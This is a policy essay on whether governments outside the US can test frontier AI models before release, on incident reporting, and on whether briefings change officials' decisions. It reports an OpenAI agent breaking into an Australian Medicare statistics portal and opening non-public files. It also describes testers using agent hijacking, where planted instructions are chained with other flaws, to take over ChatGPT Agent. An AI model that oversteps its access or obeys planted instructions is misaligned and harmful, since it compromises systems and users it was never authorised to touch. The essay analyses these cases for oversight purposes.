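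The White House reportedly asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a long delay has the same effect on an institute that tests before release. If a company gives American reviewers a model 30 days before release and they take 25 days, the British testers have five days left.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its ban (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The next day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Press Association described this as a reversal of the ban (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*).

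Narayan confirmed less than the headlines suggested. Gemini 4 Argon is Google's model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

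The usual figure for the interruption, 17 days, seems to be the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story, and neither the company nor the minister has said when, or whether, UK AISI received it. Narayan told Parliament in March that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute tests or can use, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament (2026)). This policy may protect the institute's relations with the labs, but it prevents outsiders from judging how much access the institute has or what it would lose without it.

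### What the voluntary agreements offer

The labs had their own reasons to let governments test their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two unknown vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers then combined them with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI agent to follow. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

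OpenAI thus got free help from people who know both computer security and AI. It also worked with UK AISI on safeguards against the misuse of biology, a subject on which governments hold secrets. It acknowledges that stronger safeguards also encourage people to adopt its products. This is the company's own account, so it features cases that went well.

In return, governments learn about a model before the public does and can build working relationships with the people who made it. But companies can usually end a voluntary agreement, or interpret it narrowly, without breaking any law. A government with secret knowledge of weapons or networks has something to offer these companies. A small country without a testing team has much less, though it might interest a lab by offering people who can test safeguards in a language the lab's staff do not speak.

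### The EU's power to evaluate models

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a stronger power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models. It can do so to check a developer's compliance when the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through the company's ordinary interface or by other means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

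The Commission would still have had trouble getting Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had offered it only to American organisations, so, like Mythos Preview, it was not on the EU market. The Act also exempts most research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's power is therefore most useful after release, when it could force a company to let experts test a model more deeply than a customer can, and much less useful for giving Europeans an early warning.

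European law cannot overrule Washington either. If the US government forbade a company to show its source code to foreigners and the Commission demanded to see it, the company would have to break one of the two laws or leave the European market. The threat of a fine might still help, because it would give the company a reason to lobby Washington for an exception.

The Commission also needs people who can use the power. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, points out that the post of lead scientific adviser to the AI Office was still empty in April, although applications had opened in late 2024. The Office's technology specialists were on annual contracts, renewable up to a total of six years. Farrell wants Europe to combine British expertise with the EU's ability to enforce rules. This would suit a member state with few testers, but it could make labs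 as guarded with British researchers as they may be with Germany's institute.

### What nobody told Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI reportedly learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September. According to LBC, his government knows of no access to personal medical records and has found no evidence of a wider compromise.

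If those dates are right, OpenAI took between one and three months to discover what its agent had done, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the victim. Australia might have had a copy of the model throughout this time and still not known about the break-in, because a test can show that a model is able to break into a government website, but only OpenAI's logs or the portal's could show that it had done so.

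Weeks before the breach, DSIT had announced an agreement between Britain and Australia to share information about frontier AI. The agreement could not help here, because an institute cannot pass on information that a company has not given it.

Incident reports also improve tests. After testing GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI's researchers concluded that information about past incidents was valuable for assessing a model's behaviour. With it, they could build simulations that resembled real cases, though they warned that these would not necessarily reveal new kinds of failure. A government that has to choose what to request from a lab first might therefore do better to ask for prompt incident reports than for an early copy of the next model.

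Few rules require such reports. In early September, before Australia's disclosure, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether they were adequate. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to LBC and 10 Downing Street, but they could not report an attack they had not noticed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But it defines these mainly by grave harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so opening files on a statistics portal might not qualify.

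A government could use its contracts to require any company that sells it AI to report, within, say, 72 hours of discovery, that one of the company's agents had entered a government system without permission. This duty applies only once the company discovers the intrusion, so the contract should also require the company to keep logs and search them.

Britain suffered a cyberattack on its work and pensions ministry in November despite its better access to models. Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, The Straits Times reported. On the fifth day, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of the ministry's online services, according to TRT Haber, and the government had not said who was responsible. Ministers could have learned from early tests that such attacks were becoming easier, but not who would carry one out or when.

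### Testing what anyone can download

Neither a lab nor Washington can take an open-weight model away from a government that has downloaded it. The American review process announced in August covers only closed models (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026)). Testers can remove an open-weight model's refusals themselves, which allows some of the deeper testing that would otherwise require a company's help. They can also repeat a test a year later on exactly the same version. However, they still depend on developers for new open-weight models, and developers may stop publishing them.

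A government that can study only open-weight models sees new capabilities later than one with access to the best closed models. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

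If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimates, a gap of four to seven months means that the best closed models can do tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can (2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)). A government that tested only open models could multiply the task lengths it measured by that factor to get a rough estimate for the best closed models.

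Judging closed models by testing open ones works badly when progress comes in jumps, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, the institute's simulated network. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one as good as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Someone who had tested only open models until then might have badly underestimated what closed ones could do.

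The institute also warns against applying its result to other abilities. An open model that is six months behind at hacking may be much further behind at biology or persuasion, or hardly behind at all. A ministry worried about pathogens would need a separate comparison, which few of its staff could safely run.

Published reports partly make up for a lack of access to the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists limits that UK AISI disclosed with its Zero Energy results. Besides the lack of human defenders, the testers had turned off a Windows password protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A router setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. With these details, an official who has never used the model can judge how far the result applies in their own country.

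That official cannot easily check the result, because a second institute would need OpenAI's permission and a similar network to attack. The test used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI told reporters that it had released the model with stricter protections. Any government could afford to repeat the test, since the median run cost $168.

Countries without testers therefore have a stake in Britain's access, even if they never get access themselves. American reviews may not be a substitute, because the Trump administration has declined to publish its framework for AI security. Groups from the left and the right have asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). If Washington did all the early testing and kept the results secret, a ministry in Nairobi would have to rely on the companies'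 own reports.

### Which decisions can wait half a year

A government that takes two years to draft an employment law can wait six months for a better test, as long as it can amend the draft. The same is probably true of decisions about school curricula. Officials making these decisions need to know roughly how fast AI is improving and how people use it, and they can learn both from models on sale.

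Much cyber defence does not depend on the newest results, since even the National Cyber Security Centre's advice after Zero Energy was not new. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations with weaker networks already had enough reason to act because of what earlier models could do.

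Early results matter more when a government has little time to act and cannot undo a mistake. If testers find that a model helps people make a pathogen, the developer can strengthen the safeguards before release. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. A bank that has put off replacing an exposed system also needs to know as soon as possible if a new model can break into it.

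Early warnings are more valuable in such cases because open models take time to catch up. When testers show that a closed model has a new hacking ability, other governments learn roughly how long they have to prepare. If the gap holds, criminals may be able to download something similar, without working safeguards, within 4 to 7 months. A government without access to the closed model can still use that time if it reads a reliable report on it, but loses all of it if it first learns of the ability by testing the open model.

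The case for early access is strongest for a few urgent security decisions, and at least one trustworthy body needs that access. The case for every country to demand its own copy of every new model is much weaker.

### Comparing the advice

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of advice written with and without early access, though UK AISI could produce one fairly cheaply. For each of its next twelve early tests, it could ask two small teams to each write two pages of advice for the same minister by the same date. One team would see the test results, while the other would have only public information, such as the company's report, earlier published tests and work on open-weight models. Officials would then say what they would do after reading a paper, without knowing which team had written it.

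The institute would have to keep the papers secret for a time, but it could publish how often the decisions differed and on what subjects. Six months later, it could ask outside experts which advice had turned out better. If the papers differed only in their figures, other governments would learn they could rely on published work. If the papers led to different decisions about cyberattacks or biology, those governments should bargain for access in these fields, or for a promise that Britain would pass on urgent findings.

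Events in September 2026 provide a small version of this comparison. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but could not test Mythos 5.1, and it presumably advised ministers on both. Someone with access to both sets of advice could check whether the advice on Mythos 5.1 was vaguer, later or wrong. But the models differed in ability and in who could use them, so one pair would not prove much.

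Even twelve tests would leave some doubt. If early access changed no decisions in any of them, it could still change decisions for up to 22 per cent of releases, because at that rate twelve tests in a row would show no change about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). And if early testing stopped even one dangerous model from being released with weak safeguards, that could justify the effort spent on the other eleven.

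## Do briefings and training change what governments do?

People who recommend briefings and courses assume that officials who understand AI better will decide differently. They expect, for example, that a finance ministry will replace its old payments system sooner if it learns the system could be exposed by summer 2027. A sceptic can reply that the ministry always knew the system was old, and kept it because a replacement costs money now and helps only after the next election. On this view, ministers act when they have something to gain or when an attack forces them to, and a briefing mostly changes what they say.

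Economists and political scientists have studied parts of this question by giving information or training to officials chosen at random and comparing them with officials who got none. Most of these experiments are about tax or child health, but a few are about AI.

### Tax letters and deworming pills

Brazilian mayors are a useful stand-in for heads of government because they have considerable power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay taxes. A presenter explained the trials showing that such letters work and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent these letters.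 Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points.

Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so an invitation changed policy in roughly 4 municipalities in every 100 (0.38 × 10). That is a large effect for a 45-minute briefing and a leaflet. Mayors who could not stand again seemed as likely to attend and adopt the letters as those who could, which suggests that re-election was not the only motive.

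But a reminder letter is cheap, simple and brings in money, so mayors had little reason to resist it. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would also change expensive policies. They also cannot rule out that the session simply drew attention to unpaid tax, or that a recommendation alone would have worked as well. In cyber defence, disconnecting systems that do not need the internet is also fairly cheap and simple, but replacing a payments system is not.

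A longer course had larger effects in Pakistan, though mainly on what officials said they would do. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) studied about 200 new members of the country's elite civil service. A lottery gave each of them either a textbook on telling cause from coincidence in data or a self-help book. Both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words on their book, then watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it.

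Six months after receiving the books, the officials had to choose between computer labs for a town's schools and deworming treatment for the pupils. The researchers recommended the labs, so that nobody would pick deworming to please them. They then showed everyone a summary of a trial in which deworming had raised earnings 20 years later by 13 per cent. The share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent among officials who had studied statistics, but did not change in the self-help group.

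The choice was part of a questionnaire, and no school got labs or pills because of it. The trained officials also scored better in the academy's regular exams, which the researchers had not set. But they had reasons to pay attention that few half-day courses on AI give officials: the workshop counted for 5 per cent of the graduation requirements, results at the academy affect postings, and the best essays won vouchers of up to $150.

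Incentives and information may work better together than alone. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes a study in Ethiopia in which rewarding civil servants for gathering evidence before a decision significantly reduced errors in their beliefs. A ministry could do something similar by grading staff on their AI training and counting the grades towards promotion.

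In Pakistan, trained officials offered much more public money for randomised trials, and half as much as before for evidence that only showed a correlation. This should worry anyone who designs a course on AI, because nobody can run a randomised trial of a model that does not exist yet. An official who learns to trust only such trials might dismiss UK AISI's trend estimates, although a ministry planning for 2029 has little better evidence to use.

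### Persuaded or better informed?

In *AI Education as State Capacity*, the same three researchers (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) randomly assigned elite Pakistani officials to AI workshops. The training made them more willing to adopt AI and affected decisions such as how much money went to digitisation. Citizens using an online platform rated the trained officials higher, particularly for their work on land disputes. The researchers also randomly assigned some officials to "AI fairness activism", which made them less willing to adopt AI, reduced digitisation funding and lowered their ratings.

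This result is evidence that training can affect decisions, but it does not show that training improves them. Two kinds of teaching pushed spending in opposite directions, and the experiment cannot show which level of spending was right. Officials may have learned something true about AI, or they may have adopted their teachers' enthusiasm or worry.

Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021) registered a plan, *Training Policymakers in AI*, to assign 300 officials to a workshop on AI's benefits, one on its dangers or neither, over two days in November 2021. If the 2024 results come from that trial, two days of teaching were enough to affect public spending. Ministries would then have good reason to check who wrote a course's syllabus before sending officials on it.

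Officials can also misread accurate evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, questioned officials, aid staff and researchers, mainly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme and how sure they were, saw new results, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville compared their answers with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical way to combine an existing belief with new evidence. In its simplest form, the new estimate is

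*μ*₁ = *μ*₀ + *k*(*Y* − *μ*₀), where *k* = *v*₀² / (*v*₀² + *v*²).

Here *μ*₀ is the old estimate, *Y* is the new result, and *v*₀ and *v* are their uncertainties, measured as standard deviations. Suppose an official expects a chatbot to shorten calls to the tax office by 10 per cent, with an uncertainty of 5 points. A small trial reports 30 per cent, with an uncertainty of 10 points. Then *k* is 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2, and she should expect 14 per cent. If she overlooks the trial's greater uncertainty and gives it the same weight as her own estimate, she will expect 20 per cent.

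Participants made this kind of mistake and also changed their minds more after good news than after bad. Together, the two habits could lead them to expect almost 10 per cent more from a programme than Bayes' rule would justify. Their range of uncertainty could also be 31 per cent too narrow. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, though they said they knew less about the programmes.

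These findings come from only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the workshops, because the rest didn't have time to take part during breaks. If the same habits apply to AI, a minister may give too much weight to a reassuring claim about safeguards and too little to an equally well-supported warning. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw the number of cases instead of a margin of error. Briefing writers could therefore report the result of a new model's test as "three attempts out of ten".

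A briefing can't influence officials who never open it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to test what makes American state legislators look at information about AI, emailing more than 7,300 legislative offices. Emails with expert information got 28 per cent more engagement than emails that only described the think tank, and emails with a story got 34 per cent more. According to The Living Library, one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that legislators of both parties found ethical arguments as engaging as economic ones.

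"Engagement" here meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, which are much smaller steps than voting for a law. *How Do Organizations Learn?*, by Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma, reports an experiment inside the World Bank that varied whether senior or junior staff received research on generative AI. The findings spread further when senior staff received them, which gives some support for briefing leaders first. But this experiment also didn't measure decisions, only how information spread.

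### Four days in November 2026

A briefing may have changed policy in Britain, though the case is less clear than it first seems. Andy Burnham received UK AISI's letter on Sunday 29 November. The next day he told MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, and to seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact".

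But the government's actions probably had several causes. Hackers had attacked the work and pensions ministry on the Friday, Vanguard reported, and on the Saturday Burnham had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 10 Downing Street also mentions conversations with UK AISI "over recent days", so Burnham may have heard the letter's argument before he read it.

| Action | Likely origin |
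|---|---|
| Investigation of the attack and a review of all departments' cyber defences | The attack |
| £500 million for testing AI, cyber defence and public services | The Budget, before the letter |
| Tougher cybersecurity rules for essential services | A bill that the government was already taking through Parliament |
| A review of whether those rules should cover government services | Probably the attack |
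| A National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Probably work that began before either |
| Draft international standards from UK AISI | The letter proposed draft standards, though earlier talks may have settled this |
| A cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | Unclear |
| A G20 agreement on AI | Unclear, though Britain was already due to take the presidency |

The draft standards match the letter most closely, but the institute could have agreed on them with Burnham's staff before putting them in the letter. Burnham had asked the institute to publish its letter, and a prime minister who had already decided to act would also want public support from experts.

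The attack cannot easily explain everything either. It gave Burnham an obvious reason to review computer security, but much less reason to seek an international agreement about AI that improves itself. He also depended on experts to interpret the attack. He told MPs that its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, a conclusion few ministers could have reached alone.

Measuring the letter's effect would require knowing what Burnham would have said on Monday without it. There is nobody to compare him with, because no other prime minister faced the same attack and had the same conversations but got no letter.

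### Germany after Mythos

Germany decided in June 2026 to create its AI institute, two months after the Mythos announcement and with models like Mythos in mind. The announcement plausibly contributed to the decision.

dpa-AFX mentions several other things that may have contributed. More of the EU's AI Act was due to take effect on 2 August, and Germany was preparing the network agency to enforce it. The BSI had attended an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul the previous December. The National Security Council, which took the decision, was only about a year old, so earlier governments had no such body to make a quick decision.

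The Mythos announcement is also hard to classify as an event or a briefing. There is no public evidence that anyone had used the model to attack Germany, and ministers could have learned about it from Anthropic's report, UK AISI's tests, the press and the BSI's talks with the company. Germany's decision could therefore count as evidence that events decide policy or that information does.

The two years before Mythos are more revealing. Germany had supported such institutes on paper since May 2024, and at least one group recommended a German one in 2025, but the government did not create one. Advice alone was evidently not enough. It may still have mattered in June, because a government in a hurry could draw on existing proposals and copy a British example. If so, a briefing that leads to no action within a month has not necessarily failed.

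News alone does not explain when or how a government responds. France had founded an institute more than a year earlier, with no news comparable to Mythos to prompt it.

### Testing Leicht's prediction

Leicht predicted that no single event would get the middle powers to make foreign-policy concessions that required real sacrifice. This is narrower than predicting that no event would get any response from them, which had proved wrong by June 2026. He warned against giving too much weight to big announcements and proposed judging countries by what they did. By his rough count, the leading powers were planning five projects to build AI infrastructure for every one that most middle powers announced.

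Germany's record in 2026 mostly supports Leicht's warning. The institute opened quickly, but in late October it still had no settled long-term funding, and the BSI had not tested Mythos. A permanent budget and a successful independent test by the end of 2027 would be good evidence that Germany was serious about the institute. If the institute is still borrowing all its staff by then, Leicht will have been right to discount the announcement.

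Britain has committed more money, but it is a poor test of the prediction because Leicht already considered it "uniquely aware" of what AI progress means. Even the Budget's £500 million is less than 0.05 per cent of a year's public spending. The G20 agreement is still only an aim, and it would need support from other governments, including that of the United States, whose president has warned against slowing AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed Burnham's call the same day, but that is also only a statement.

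Other middle powers offer little evidence against his view. Canada's substantial commitment of £1.1 billion to domestic computing came before Mythos, so the model cannot have prompted it. Britain's agreements with Australia and Germany don't specify how many staff will be exchanged. No middle power is publicly known to have made a major foreign-policy concession because of Mythos or the attack on the British ministry, though such talks could be secret, which weakens this evidence.

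Leicht seems to have misjudged what would alarm governments. He was thinking about gradual economic decline, whereas Mythos raised the prospect of sudden cyberattacks. He also expected better-informed governments to want American AI more, but in 2026 Germany and Britain responded mainly by planning to test it and calling for rules to control it. Their leaders may have become much more aware of AI without coming any closer to the bargains he recommends.

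### How to find out

Governments could use the courses they already run to learn much more about whether training changes officials' work. Demand for UK AISI's course is reportedly high, so its organisers could allocate places by lottery and let those who miss out attend six months later. In the meantime, the organisers would have two similar groups to compare. Independent readers could review policy papers from both groups without knowing who had taken the course. They could check whether each paper states its assumption about how fast AI will improve, and whether its recommendation would still make sense if AI improved faster.

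The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 32 per cent of untrained officials and 42 per cent of trained ones write a paper that passes this check, a difference as big as the one in Brazil. The organisers would need about 365 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. UK AISI's course has reached about 400 people in total, and an experiment that split that many into two equal groups would detect the difference only slightly more than half the time. Several countries could run the same lottery and combine their results.

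A prime minister cannot be one of 365, but her staff can record what she thinks before and after a briefing. They might ask how likely it is that an open-weight model will solve UK AISI's Zero Energy test by the end of April 2027. Suppose she says 20 per cent beforehand and 60 per cent afterwards. A common way to score a forecast is to take

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability she gave and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If a model does solve the test, her score improves from 0.64 to 0.16. If none does, it worsens from 0.04 to 0.36. One question would prove little, but over 50 questions her staff could see whether briefings had made her more accurate or only more alarmed. That is exactly what the Pakistani experiment on AI training cannot show.

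Before and after each briefing, a leader's staff should also write down what she plans to do, then check three months later what she did. A leader who changes her forecast but not her plans may have a good reason, such as a shortage of money, and her advisers could use the record to ask about it. The record would have to stay confidential, at least for a time, or she would give the answers she wanted the public to read.

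Too few officials return from postings for a proper experiment, but their ministries could still record what job each one has after six months, one year and two years, which decisions they advised on, and whether the ministry took the advice. The best comparison group would be candidates who nearly got the posting, since they were probably similar in ability and ambition. A ministry that sends two people a year would need ten years to collect twenty cases, so the international network of AI institutes could gather these records from all its members.
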